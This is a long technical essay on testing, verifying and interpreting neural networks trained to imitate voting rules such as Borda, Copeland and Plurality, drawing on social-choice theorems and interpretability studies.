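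Li and colleagues wrote a penalty for violating monotonicity, the principle that more support should never harm a candidate. It adds up every decrease in a candidate's probability of winning when one voter gives her slightly more support. When the network learned to maximise measures of the voters' total welfare, the penalty fell to zero even when it was not part of the loss, because those measures are themselves monotone. The penalty also fell when the network imitated the single transferable vote, which is not monotone, and its accuracy did not suffer. The network matched that rule on only about half of the elections, so it could change many of its answers without losing accuracy.

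The penalty suits score ballots better than ranked ballots. On a ranked ballot, a voter who moves A from second place to first must move another candidate down. The penalty covers how A's higher position affects A's chances, but not how the other candidate's lower position affects them. So a network could incur no penalty and still violate monotonicity on ranked ballots.

### What each method guarantees on an unseen profile

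Renamed copies, carefully chosen labels and penalties all influence the weights, but none restricts what the finished network can do, so they guarantee nothing about a particular profile it has never processed. Testing can only put an upper bound on how often violations occur. If 400 random profiles show no violation of the Condorcet principle, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.75%, as long as later elections come from the same distribution. An official who searches for a profile with a violation may still find one.

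A network's design can also guarantee principles other than the two symmetries for every profile. Li and colleagues point out that a network must satisfy the Condorcet principle if it can elect only members of the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, she is the only member of this set. A program can find the set from the pairwise counts and exclude everyone else before the network's scores determine the winner.

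This does not guarantee the Pareto principle. Suppose three voters rank the candidates C, D, A, B; B, C, D, A; and A, B, C, D. Everyone prefers C to D, but A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the Smith set contains all four. The program would have to exclude D separately. Excluding every such candidate always leaves someone to elect, because a candidate whom everyone prefers to a member of the Smith set is also in the set.

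| Method | Axioms it can address | Guarantee on an unseen profile |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reordered copies | Neutrality, anonymity | None |
| Labels with the fewest violations | Axioms that a single profile can violate | None |
| Penalties in the loss | Any axiom with a suitable formula | None |
| Symmetric architecture, or averaging over all versions | Anonymity, neutrality | Always satisfied |
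| Excluding candidates before the choice | Condorcet, Pareto | Always satisfied |

No method can guarantee independence together with anonymity and the Pareto principle, because Arrow's theorem also applies to networks. But a symmetric network with both exclusions would satisfy the other four axioms on every profile, even with random weights. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's test, the two-candidate elections would also give it a score of about 25% for independence. Its average before training would therefore be at least about 85%, compared with 87.6% for their best trained network.

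## How can one test which rule a network has learned?

One can test which rule a network has learned by running it on chosen elections, without looking at its weights. The most useful elections are ones where known rules elect different candidates, and pairs that differ only in something a given rule ignores. Such tests can quickly show that a network has not learned a given rule. Proving that a network computes a rule is much harder, and is feasible only for small elections or small networks.

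### Elections on which the rules disagree

Black's rule and Borda choose the same winners on about 95% of random profiles, so most of a random test set cannot show which of the two a network computes. A tester can discard those profiles and measure accuracy only on the disputed ones. Suppose two networks each match Borda on about 95% of all profiles. One computes Black's rule, and the other computes Borda with errors spread evenly over all profiles. On the disputed profiles, the first never matches Borda, while the second still matches it about 95% of the time. Collecting 1,000 disputed profiles takes about 20,000 random ones, which take little compute to generate.

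One well-chosen election can distinguish more than two rules. In *Minimal voting paradoxes*, Brandt, Matthäus and Saile (2022) used integer programming, a method for solving systems of inequalities in whole numbers, to find small elections with surprising results. One has 14 voters and a different winner under each of five kinds of rule.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, C, B, D, E |
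| 4 | E, B, C, D, A |
| 3 | D, C, B, E, A |
| 2 | B, D, E, C, A |

Plurality elects A, who has five first places. Borda elects B, with 36 points to C's 34. C beats every rival in a two-way contest, so every rule that satisfies the Condorcet principle elects C. The single transferable vote eliminates C, B and E in turn and elects D. A runoff between the two candidates with the most first places, A and E, elects E by 9 votes to 5.

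This election cannot distinguish Copeland from Maximin or Black's rule, since all three elect C. Its margins are also so narrow that a network could easily elect the wrong candidate if it has learned one of these rules imperfectly. C beats B by only 8 votes to 6, and A has only one more first-place vote than E.

Disputed profiles tend to be close elections, so ordinary errors are more common on them. If a network trained on Borda elects the Condorcet winner on a disputed profile, it may be following Condorcet's principle, or it may have made an error in computing the Borda scores. Sorting the profiles by the Borda winner's lead helps separate these explanations, because such errors should become rare as the lead grows.

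### Saari's decomposition

A tester can change one election in a way that affects only some rules, instead of comparing winners on unrelated elections. The mathematician Donald Saari worked out which changes do this. With three candidates, a profile consists of six numbers, one for each possible ranking. Saari (1999) proved in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* that every such profile is a sum of four parts.

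| Part | Dimensions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1 | None: every candidate ties under every method |
| Basic | 2 | All scoring rules and all two-way contests give the same ranking |
| Condorcet | 1 | Changes two-way contests but no scoring rule |
| Reversal | 2 | Changes every scoring rule except Borda, but no two-way contest |

The parts can contain negative numbers of voters. The basic part for A, for example, has one voter for each ranking with A on top and minus one for each ranking with A at the bottom. Adding enough voters equally to all six rankings turns such a part into a real election without favouring any candidate.

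Two small groups of ballots are enough to apply this result. One is a pair of opposite rankings, such as B, A, C and C, A, B. Each candidate beats each other candidate on exactly one of the two ballots and gets two Borda points in total, so adding the pair doesn't change the Borda winner or any two-way majority. But it gives B and C one first-place vote each and A none, which can change the Plurality winner.

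The other group is a cycle, such as A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Each candidate is ranked first, second and third once each, so all three get the same number of points under any scoring rule. But two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B, so the cycle can change the results of the two-way contests and therefore the Copeland winner.

Both groups exist for any number of candidates. A ranking and its opposite always cancel in the two-way contests, and the m rotations of a ranking of m candidates put each candidate in every place once. *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari, 2000) extends the theory beyond three candidates.

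### Three elections that separate three rules

The test starts with five ballots, three ranking the candidates A, B, C and two ranking them B, C, A. In separate trials, the tester adds two copies of the opposite pair or two copies of the cycle to these ballots.

| | Five original ballots | With two pairs | With two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| First places for A, B, C | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 4, 2 | 5, 4, 2 |
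| Borda points for A, B, C | 6, 7, 2 | 10, 11, 6 | 12, 13, 8 |
| A against B | 3–2 | 5–4 | 5–6 |
| A against C | 3–2 | 5–4 | 7–4 |
| B against C | 5–0 | 7–2 | 7–4 |
| **Plurality winner** | A | B | A |
| **Borda winner** | B | B | B |
| **Copeland winner** | A | A | B |

The decomposition shows that Plurality and Copeland elect A in the original election for different reasons. The basic part of this profile ranks B first, A second and C third, as Borda does. A wins under Plurality because of the reversal part, which the pairs offset. A wins under Copeland because of the Condorcet part, whose weight the two added cycles reduce from 5/6 to −1/6. Under either rule, B wins once the part that made A win is nearly gone or works in the opposite direction.

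If the network were certain to compute one of the three rules, any two of the three elections would be enough to identify which. The remaining election checks that assumption. For example, a network that elects B, A and A computes none of the three rules.

However, the test does not identify a unique rule. Every rule that satisfies the Condorcet principle gives the same winners as Copeland, because the Condorcet winner is A in the original election and after the pairs are added, and B after the cycles are added. Many scoring rules also give the same winners as Borda. If a rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, A has 3 points in the original election and B has 2 + 3s, so B wins if s is more than 1/3. All rules with s between 1/3 and 1, including Borda (s = 1/2), elect B in all three elections.

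More elections of the same form can narrow the range for s. If p voters rank A, B, C and a smaller number q rank B, C, A, then B wins exactly when s is greater than (p − q)/p. This threshold is 0.4 with p = 5 and q = 3, and about 0.57 with p = 7 and q = 3. A network that elects B in the first election and A in the second behaves like a scoring rule with s between the two thresholds. With up to 55 voters, a tester can narrow the range to between 0.486 and 0.514, but the elections become closer as the range narrows. With p = 35 and q = 18, which gives the 0.486 threshold, B beats A under Borda by 71 points to 70.

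Telling the Condorcet rules apart requires an election without a Condorcet winner, such as the nine-voter majority cycle introduced at the start. In that election, Copeland gives a three-way tie, Maximin elects A alone, and Black's rule elects A and B, who have 10 Borda points each.

Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, show that Maximin, Kemeny's rule and Dodgson's rule always elect the same winners when there are three candidates. They also show that Stable Voting elects those winners if no two candidates tie head-to-head. A tester therefore needs elections with four or more candidates to tell all of these rules apart.

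Every decisive margin in the three elections is a single vote or point, so a network could fail the test because of the near-tie errors discussed earlier. To check whether a wrong winner is an isolated error, one can run each election with the candidates named in all six possible ways and the ballots in many orders. One can also submit every ballot five times, which widens the margins from one to five and brings the largest election to 55 voters, the limit for some of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks. Repeating the ballots doesn't help with a network that averages over the voters, because the average stays the same.

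### Changes that the rule should ignore

The same idea works on large numbers of random profiles. The tester runs the network on a profile, changes the profile in a way that doesn't affect the winners under the rule, and checks that the network's winners stay the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and its advantage is that nobody has to know the correct winner. The tests of anonymity and neutrality described earlier are of this kind, but all the usual rules pass them, so the tester needs other changes to tell one rule from another.

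| Change to the profile | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every ballot below first place | Ignores | Can change | Can change |
| Add two opposite rankings | Can change | Ignores | Ignores |
| Add all rotations of one ranking | Ignores | Ignores | Can change |
| Change ballots without changing the result of any two-way contest | Can change | Can change | Ignores |
| Submit every ballot twice | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

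If a network trained on Plurality changes its winner when only the lower places on the ballots change, it is using information that Plurality ignores. This is direct evidence about one of the three meanings of "the right reasons", and it doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

A network can also pass for the wrong reason. One that always elects candidate 1 passes every test in the table, and one that computes Borda passes many tests of Copeland because most elections have a clear winner that a small change can't overturn. The tester therefore needs changes that should alter the winner as well as changes that should not. It also helps to apply the same test to Plurality, Borda and Copeland and compare how often each changes its winner with how often the network does.

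A network that passes one kind of test could still have learned any of many rules. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) calls the requirement that opposite rankings cancel "Neutral Reversal" and describes a rule that satisfies it but isn't based on two-way contests. The rule gives a candidate 1 point for each first place and −1 for each last place. With three candidates this is the same as Borda, but with four or more it ignores how voters order the candidates between first and last place.

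Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's software package pref_voting (2025) includes several of these checks, with functions that test a voting method for Neutral Reversal and many other axioms. A researcher could wrap a trained network as a voting method and test it with the same code. None of the experiments on voting networks described so far added opposite pairs or cycles.

### Merging electorates and Young's theorem

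Theorems that characterise a voting rule show which of the countless possible changes to a profile matter for testing. Such a theorem lists axioms that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies together. If a network computes any other rule, it must violate at least one of these axioms on some profile.

In 1975, Peyton Young proved the central theorem of this kind, which states that a voting rule is a scoring rule exactly when it is anonymous, neutral, consistent and continuous. For rules that can declare ties, consistency means that if two separate electorates share at least one winner, the winners of the combined electorate are exactly the shared ones. Continuity means that if enough copies of a profile P join any other profile, every winner of the combined profile must be one of P's winners.

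One can test a network for consistency without knowing which rule it was meant to learn. The tester runs the network on two profiles and, if they share a winner, runs it on the combined profile. The election with added cycles is one such test. A network that has learned Black's rule elects A in the original five-voter election and declares a three-way tie when only the six voters in the two cycles vote. A is the only common winner, so a scoring rule would have to elect A in the combined election, but Black's rule elects B.

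No other anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies the Condorcet principle can be consistent, for the same reason. Such a rule must elect A in the original election, because A is the Condorcet winner. It must declare a three-way tie in the cycles, because renaming the candidates in rotation leaves the tally unchanged. It must then elect B in the combined election, because B is the Condorcet winner there.

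This test can also mislead, because some rules rarely fail it. According to *Minimal voting paradoxes*, Maximin with three candidates fails with very low probability. A thousand random merges might therefore find no failures, so a tester should include merges built to cause one. The electorates also need to be large enough. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that with three candidates, every Condorcet rule fails in some cases once there are eight voters, but a version of Maximin never fails with seven or fewer.

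Leaving out ties weakens the test further. If every electorate must have a single winner, Copeland can fail only with four or more candidates. This matters for Anil and Bao's networks, which learned Copeland from elections without ties.

Continuity concerns electorates of unlimited size, so it can't be tested on a network that takes at most 55 voters. It may also make no practical difference in such a network. For example, plurality with ties broken by the number of second places is consistent but not continuous. With at most 55 voters, it elects the same winners as a scoring rule that gives 1 point for first place, 0.01 for second and nothing below, because 55 second places are worth less than one first place.

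Once a network has passed the merging test, two more of Young's axioms can distinguish Borda from other scoring rules. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) lists the axioms from his 1974 theorem on Borda: neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when there is only one voter, her top choice wins. Cancellation requires that all candidates tie whenever every two-way contest is tied. Two voters with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B are enough to test cancellation. Borda elects all three candidates, but Plurality elects only B and C. Copeland satisfies faithfulness and cancellation but fails consistency.

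*A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022) recounts a theorem that Plurality is the only anonymous, neutral, consistent and faithful rule when each ballot names only one candidate. Before applying this theorem to a network that receives full rankings, a tester must check that the network ignores everything below first place.

These theorems apply to rules that satisfy the axioms exactly, while networks satisfy them only approximately. Young's theorem does not imply that a rule with a 99% pass rate on all four axioms is close to a scoring rule, so a nearly perfect record only suggests that the network has learned one. A clear failure with a wide margin is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the network does not compute any scoring rule.

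### Larger elections and different voters

Anil and Bao's networks largely kept their accuracy when the number of voters doubled, but this is weak evidence of which rule they learned, because several rules pick the same winner in most of the larger elections. Elections in which the rules disagree would be more informative. In the 14-voter election, five kinds of rule each pick a different winner. If a tester submits each ballot ten times, making 140 voters, each kind of rule should keep its original winner, provided the rule that picks C does so because C is the Condorcet winner.

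Results on new kinds of voters are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anil and Bao's networks were more accurate on real preferences than on artificial elections, but if the real elections had clearer winners, a network that had learned a different rule could also have been more accurate on them.

A fall in accuracy can be more revealing. The fall described earlier showed that Matone and colleagues' Borda network was not simply adding up its pairwise counts.

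### The smallest disagreement

An average over thousands of elections can hide a serious error, and Anil and Bao warn against relying on their networks before someone has analysed the worst case. One can look for such errors by searching for the smallest profile on which a network and a rule disagree. A person can check a small profile by hand, and it may show what the network does differently.

Results about known rules can help a tester choose elections. *Minimal voting paradoxes* finds that with three candidates, Borda needs at least five voters to elect a single winner other than the Condorcet winner. So if ties are left out, no three-candidate election with fewer voters than the five-voter example above can distinguish Black's rule from Borda when there is a Condorcet winner. Heilmaier's master's thesis (2020) gives minimal profiles on which two rules differ, for many pairs of rules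 with three and four candidates.

A tester can start with any profile on which the network disagrees with the rule and remove voters one at a time until removing any other voter would end the disagreement. The resulting profile may not be the smallest possible.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with eight voters and five candidates, in which a network trained on axioms rather than on a known rule elects A. Borda elects B, by 21 points to 20, and so does Copeland, because B wins three pairwise contests and A wins two. A and B tie 4–4 against each other. The network may have learned a new rule that favours A here, or it may have chosen wrongly in a nearly even election. To find out, a tester could move B up on one ballot after another and see how large B's lead must become before the network elects B.

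Small elections can also be unrepresentative. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's later experiments, only about one training example in 275 had exactly five voters and three candidates. An error at that size may result from too few examples and be weak evidence about how the network handles larger elections.

### When can a computer check everything?

A network may pass any number of random tests and still fail on an untested election. If it agreed with Borda on 3 million random profiles, that would show only that it very probably disagrees on fewer than one profile in a million. With 21 voters and four candidates, it could still make up to about 10²³ errors. Someone could also train a network to elect a favoured candidate only when a few particular ballots occur together, and random tests would almost never reveal this.

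Checking every election avoids the problem. If the network is anonymous by design, this is more practical than it looks from these numbers, because each tally needs to be checked only once.

| Candidates | Voters | Number of tallies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 55 | 56 million |
| 4 | Up to 10 | 131 million |
| 5 | Up to 5 | 235 million |
| 4 | Up to 55 | About 10²⁰ |

Hornischer and Terzopoulou's averaging network for up to 55 voters has 45,585 weights, so a laptop could run it on all 56 million three-candidate tallies and list every case where it disagrees with Borda. If the network is also neutral by design, about a sixth of the tallies are enough. Exhaustive testing is harder for a plain network because the order of the ballots matters too, and ten voters with three candidates already have 60 million possible profiles.

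Checking every election up to a given size proves nothing about larger elections, as tests of ordinary voting rules show. The pref_voting database records exhaustive searches for violations of monotonicity, using ballots that allow ties. For Stable Voting, the search found no violation with three candidates and up to 17 voters, but found one with four candidates and only four voters.

Formal verification proves a claim for all elections at once instead of testing it on a list of them. Researchers already use this approach for voting rules. *Minimal voting paradoxes* writes a rule and a paradox as a system of inequalities for elections of a given size. If the system has no solution, the paradox can't occur in those elections. The method works for up to about 10 candidates and 20 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) instead searches over all possible rules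 with a program that solves logical problems. The search became unmanageable with five candidates, because each voter then has 120 possible rankings.

A small neural network also fits into such a system. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks combine weighted sums with a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Let x be the input of this function, y its output and M a number larger than x can ever be in size. The following conditions give y the correct value, where z must be 0 or 1:

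y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mz, y ≤ x + M(1 − z).

If z is 1, y equals x, and if z is 0, y is 0. The plain network has four layers of 128 such units, so it needs 512 variables like z, besides those that describe the ballots. For an averaging network and a fixed number of voters, describing the ballots takes only one whole number per possible ranking, or six for three candidates.

A solver can then search for an election in which B has the most Borda points but the network doesn't elect her. If it shows that none exists, that result holds for every election of that size, apart from possible rounding errors. The search time can grow exponentially with the number of variables like z, so the solver may never finish on larger networks. If the network is imperfect, the solver will also probably find a near-tie that the network gets wrong. A tester can learn more by requiring B to lead by 2 points, then 3,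 and so on, until the solver proves that no counterexample remains. This shows how far ahead B must be before the network always elects her.

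## Does looking inside the network show how it decides?

Looking inside can show how some small networks decide, but no published study seems to have examined the inner workings of a network trained to imitate a voting rule on ranked ballots. The closest evidence comes from networks that find the most frequent letter in a string, count objects or combine permutations. Researchers have recovered readable procedures from some of these networks but have disagreed about which procedure the same kind of network had learned.

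### What internal evidence could add

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that two networks with equally low loss can behave differently on inputs unlike their training examples, depending on which algorithm each has learned. Its example is from algebra, but Borda's rule provides a simpler one. With three candidates, one network could give a candidate 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Another could start every candidate with 2 points per voter, then subtract 1 for each second place and 2 for each third place. The two always reach the same totals on complete ballots.

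Suppose three voters list only A and two rank B, A, C. In the one-hot encoding, an empty place is a row of zeros, so it adds or subtracts nothing. The network that adds points gives A 8, B 4 and C 0, so A wins. The network that subtracts them gives A 8, B 10 and C 6, so B wins, because a candidate missing from a ballot loses nothing. Inspecting the weights would reveal this difference between the networks, but testing them on complete ballots could not.

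### Reading the codes of single ballots

A *Deep Sets* network encodes each ballot separately and then adds up the codes, so there are only six codes to read with three candidates and 120 with five, one for each possible ranking. Researchers also know that the ballots are combined in that sum. In a plain network, ballots can interact in any layer, so researchers would first have to find where the counting happens.

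To test for Borda, we can list the values that one number in the code takes for all six rankings, then fit them with a constant plus a weighted sum of the Borda points each ranking gives the candidates. If every number in the code fits exactly, the sum of the codes depends only on the number of voters and the Borda totals, and so do the winners the network picks. Checking just six codes would then prove that the network uses only the information that Borda uses, for elections of every size.

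This would not show that the candidate with the most points wins. With 55 voters and three candidates, checking that would involve at most 9,241 combinations of Borda totals, compared with about 5.5 million tallies.

A close but inexact fit is much weaker evidence than an exact one, because other rules' codes also resemble Borda points. The table shows how much of the variation across the six rankings the best such formula explains.

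| Number in the code | Explained by Borda points | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A's Borda points | 100% | 0% |
| 1 if the voter ranks A first, otherwise 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 if the voter prefers A to B, otherwise 0 | 89% | 11% |

For first places, the unexplained variation lies entirely in what Saari calls the reversal part, and for the comparison of A with B, it lies entirely in the Condorcet part.

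A poor fit doesn't rule out Borda either. If the code records every pairwise comparison, later layers can add up A's votes against B and C to get her Borda total. The code may also contain information that later layers ignore.

The codes are even easier to read when the network is designed to be neutral between candidates. In the network from *Objective Social Choice*, a candidate's code on a ranked ballot depends only on her place in the ranking, so seven candidates need seven codes instead of one for each of the 5,040 possible rankings. If each step down the ranking changes the code by the same amount, the sum of a candidate's codes across all ballots depends only on the number of voters and her Borda total.

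The averaging network of Hornischer and Terzopoulou would be a convenient place to start. Its first layer is a table with 100 numbers for each of the 153 possible rankings of one to five candidates. The code for their experiments is also public.

### What a probe can recover

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values that a researcher fits to predict some quantity. For a network trained on Copeland, the researcher could run several thousand random profiles through the network, record the values in a hidden layer, and fit a probe to the share of voters who prefer A to B. If the probe also predicts that share on new profiles, the layer contains that information.

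A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Suppose an untrained network assigns a random list of 100 numbers to each of the six possible rankings of three candidates, then averages the lists across voters. The six lists are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the average determines exactly what share of voters submitted each ranking. A linear probe can then recover the share of voters who prefer any one candidate to another. With five candidates there are 120 rankings, too many for their lists to be linearly independent, but a probe could still explain about 84% of the variation in any of these pairwise shares under Impartial Culture, where every ranking is equally likely. A probe should therefore be clearly more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained copy before its success counts as evidence of what the network learned.

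A probe can also mislead when quantities are correlated. It can explain 89% of the variation in the votes for A against B from a layer that contains only the three Borda totals, for the same reason as in the table. Adding a cycle of ballots distinguishes such a layer from one that contains the pairwise counts, because the cycle changes those counts without changing any candidate's lead in Borda points.

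Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-8B on what is in effect a two-candidate election. Each prompt contained two kinds of animal in varying numbers and asked which appeared more often. A probe could read the count that determines the majority from the model's internal values almost perfectly, yet the model's answers were no better than chance, so the information was present but not properly used. This was a diagnostic test with 136 test prompts and a single random seed.

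### Changing a quantity inside the network

Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its internal values and seeing whether the output changes. In activation patching, they copy some of the values from a run on one input into a run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared this method with probes on an image network that counted up to ten black shapes with 100% accuracy.

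The two methods gave conflicting results in both the middle and final layers. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the values at a shape's location, but copying those values from an image with two shapes into one with a single shape changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes at the same locations were more than 90% accurate, but copying the values had no effect. By then, the answer depended on a separate set of values that summarises the whole image. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

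A useful intervention on a Deep Sets voting network changes one quantity and leaves the others alone. For example, a researcher could adjust the hidden values so that the reading of the probe for A against B changes by one vote while the readings for all other counts stay the same. Copying the whole sum from another election would be pointless, because it is the same as running the network on that election.

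In the five-voter election used earlier, three ballots rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the expected winner under each rule if the network computes the rule from the quantities in that layer.

| Change to the internal counts | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | A |
| A against B: from 3–2 to 2–3 | A | B | B |
| B against C: from 5–0 to 3–2 | A | A | A |

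Reversing the narrow result between A and B changes only the Copeland winner. Reducing B's large majority over C changes only the Borda winner, because B still beats C but loses two points. Changing the ballots themselves can't isolate these quantities as cleanly. If two voters move C above B, for instance, they also change how many second and third places each candidate has.

If changing the network's internal count changes the winner as Copeland predicts, the count affects the decision. If the winner stays the same, the network may not use the count, or it may use a second copy stored elsewhere. Changing the count can also create a combination of values that no real election produces, so the network's response may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

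### The most frequent letter

One study, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), did recover a complete but very simple voting procedure. The researchers trained small transformers on several tasks, using strings of up to about 50 symbols. One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string, which is the same as finding the Plurality winner when each voter names one candidate.

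Researchers rewrote each transformer as a program, then removed every part that had little effect on the answers. When the task was to find the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer transformer gave a program of 56 lines and a four-layer one gave more than 16 million. Removing the parts with little effect cut both programs to three lines. The short program computes each letter's share of the string and uses these shares directly as the scores, so the most frequent letter wins.

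This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce the obvious procedure for Plurality. The transformers received the position of every letter, so they could have treated early and late "voters" differently, but the shares contain no information about order. But Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so unequal treatment is still possible in close elections.

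The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which researchers found transformers that stayed accurate on longer strings, and failed on the three for which they found none. If networks trained on Copeland follow the same pattern, those that are only about 80% accurate may contain no short program to recover.

### Disagreements about small networks

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A clock with n hours has only n² possible inputs, so researchers can check every answer and focus on how the network finds it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount how hard it was to work out the network's method.

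In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that averaged the two points on the circle instead, and some that did both. They called adding the angles the "clock" and averaging the points the "pizza".

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one more general algorithm. Each hidden unit responds to a set of related possible answers, and the correct answer is the one where many of these sets overlap. They found this pattern in plain networks and transformers with one to four layers. Whether this settles the dispute depends on the level of detail one wants, because the clock and the pizza still do different arithmetic, much as two ways of computing Borda totals do.

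A similar dispute concerned networks that combine two permutations into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that these networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. It also found that networks with the same architecture could learn different sets of matrices, so the analysis of one network may not apply to another. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and described a different procedure, in which hidden units typically detect whether the combined permutation moves a particular item to a particular place.

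In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts correctly described parts of the network but not how the parts worked together. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items and tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy without running every input. Using their explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time a full check takes. They could not prove any minimum accuracy for any of the networks using the explanation based on Stander's account.

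Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander's group had used as evidence. The results still favored Stander's explanation, even on a network that Wu's group knew did not fit it. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation more convincingly than they can confirm it.

The same kind of proof would suit voting. If the codes of a Deep Sets network are almost exactly linear in Borda points, one can calculate the most that the deviations could add up to over 55 ballots. The network is then certain to elect the Borda winner whenever her lead in the network's scores is larger than that total. The same mathematics applies because the 120 permutations of five items correspond to the 120 rankings of five candidates. But Wu and colleagues explained only about half of their networks, and each network had only 14,400 possible inputs.

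### Extracting a written rule

Hornischer and Terzopoulou ask whether a learned voting rule could be extracted in symbolic form, for example as a logic program, but leave the question to future work. *X-TREPAN* (2015) distinguishes methods that derive rules from a network's weights from those that use only its inputs and outputs. The three-line program for the most frequent letter came from the weights. Pu fitted a decision tree to the outputs of a newly learned voting rule, so the tree describes what the network does but not how it does it. The tree was readable when the network named a single winner, but noisier when several candidates could win.

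Researchers usually judge such a description by its fidelity, which *NN2Rules* (2022) defines as the share of test cases on which the extracted rules and the network agree. Like accuracy, fidelity can be high even when the description is the wrong rule. For example, Borda would have about 95% fidelity to a network that computes Black's rule, so researchers should also measure fidelity on the profiles where known rules disagree.

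Kang, Han and Xia (2023), in *Learning to Explain Voting Rules*, fitted decision trees to voting rules themselves instead of to networks. The trees use simple tests, such as whether more voters prefer A to B than prefer B to C. With three candidates, the tree for Copeland was perfect, and trees for more complex rules were also highly accurate.

How simple a rule looks as a decision tree depends on which tests the tree can use. With three candidates, A has more Borda points than B if A's lead over B, plus the difference between their votes against C, is positive. A tree that tests one difference at a time needs many branches to approximate this sum. A tree extracted from a Borda network could therefore be large because of the tests available to it, even if the network just adds up points.

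### Is another route to Borda a wrong reason?

If an analysis showed that a network finds the Borda winner by adding up pairwise votes instead of points for places on each ballot, it would be odd to say that the network had learned Borda for the wrong reasons. The two methods give the same totals, and an election official could use either.

The reason a result is right can differ from the calculation that found it. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Explainable Voting* that a chain of axioms can justify any Borda outcome in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of candidates. Such a justification is valid however the votes were counted, so even though B has the most points, a network that never computes them has not necessarily missed the reason she wins.

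A network that relies on memorised cases may fail outside the range it was trained on. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found that the later layers of a counting network either act as a look-up table or detect a count stored in the network's internal values, depending on the architecture. A voting network could likewise add up Borda points correctly and then look up the winner in a learned table of totals. It might be perfect with up to 55 voters and fail with 56. It is fair to call this a wrong reason if we expect the network to handle larger elections, since the definition of the Borda rule covers them.

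Incomplete ballots are a harder case. When three voters list only A, the network that adds points and the one that subtracts them elect different candidates. Borda's definition covers only complete rankings, so we can't call either network wrong until someone decides how the rule treats unlisted candidates.

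## Is an accurate but opaque voting rule acceptable?

A network that imitates Plurality, Borda or Copeland is useful only as an experiment. It should not be used in a real election, because the rule itself is exact, fast and readable. With 77 voters and seven candidates, Borda takes 539 additions of small whole numbers. The plain network of Hornischer and Terzopoulou takes about 69,000 additions in its first layer alone, and it gets some winners wrong. Accuracy and readability can conflict only when the exact rule is slow to compute or when nobody has written it down, and the main arguments for learned rules concern these two cases.

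### Speed on rules that are hard to compute

Finding the Kemeny winner is NP-hard, and no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. Anil and Bao trained a Set Transformer that found the right winner in 94% of random elections. They suggest that such networks may be faster than an exact solver, and note that graphics chips can process many elections at once. Such a network could suit a website that merges thousands of rankings a second and can tolerate errors in about 6% of cases.

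The argument is weaker for public elections. Labeling the training examples requires computing the exact winners, so Anil and Bao used only 3 to 10 candidates for Kemeny, and an exact method is quick at that size. It finds the best order for every pair of candidates, then for every group of three, and so on up to the full set. For each group, it tries each member in last place and reuses the best order already found for the others. This takes about 5,000 steps for ten candidates, who can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, and about 10 million steps for 20, which a laptop can easily handle.

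Many elections are easier still, because Kemeny elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise the winner comes from the Smith set, so the program can ignore all other candidates. A network would save the most time when dozens of candidates form one large majority cycle, but Anil and Bao did not test Kemeny on elections of that size.

A network that proposed a full ranking, instead of just a winner, would also be easier to trust, because anyone can count a ranking's pairwise disagreements with the ballots. An election could let anyone submit a ranking by a deadline and adopt the one with the fewest disagreements, regardless of whether a network, a solver or a person found it.

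### Rules fitted to a stated aim

Anil and Bao also trained networks to find the candidate who is best for the voters. They assumed that each voter values each candidate by some amount, called a utility, and defined the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility. They simulated elections by drawing the utilities at random and labelled each election with the best candidate. The networks received only the voters' rankings, as a real voting rule would.

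The table shows how often each method found the best candidate under three assumptions about the voters.

| Method | All divisions of utility equally likely | Strong favourites | Weak preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Optimal scoring rule | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Copeland | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
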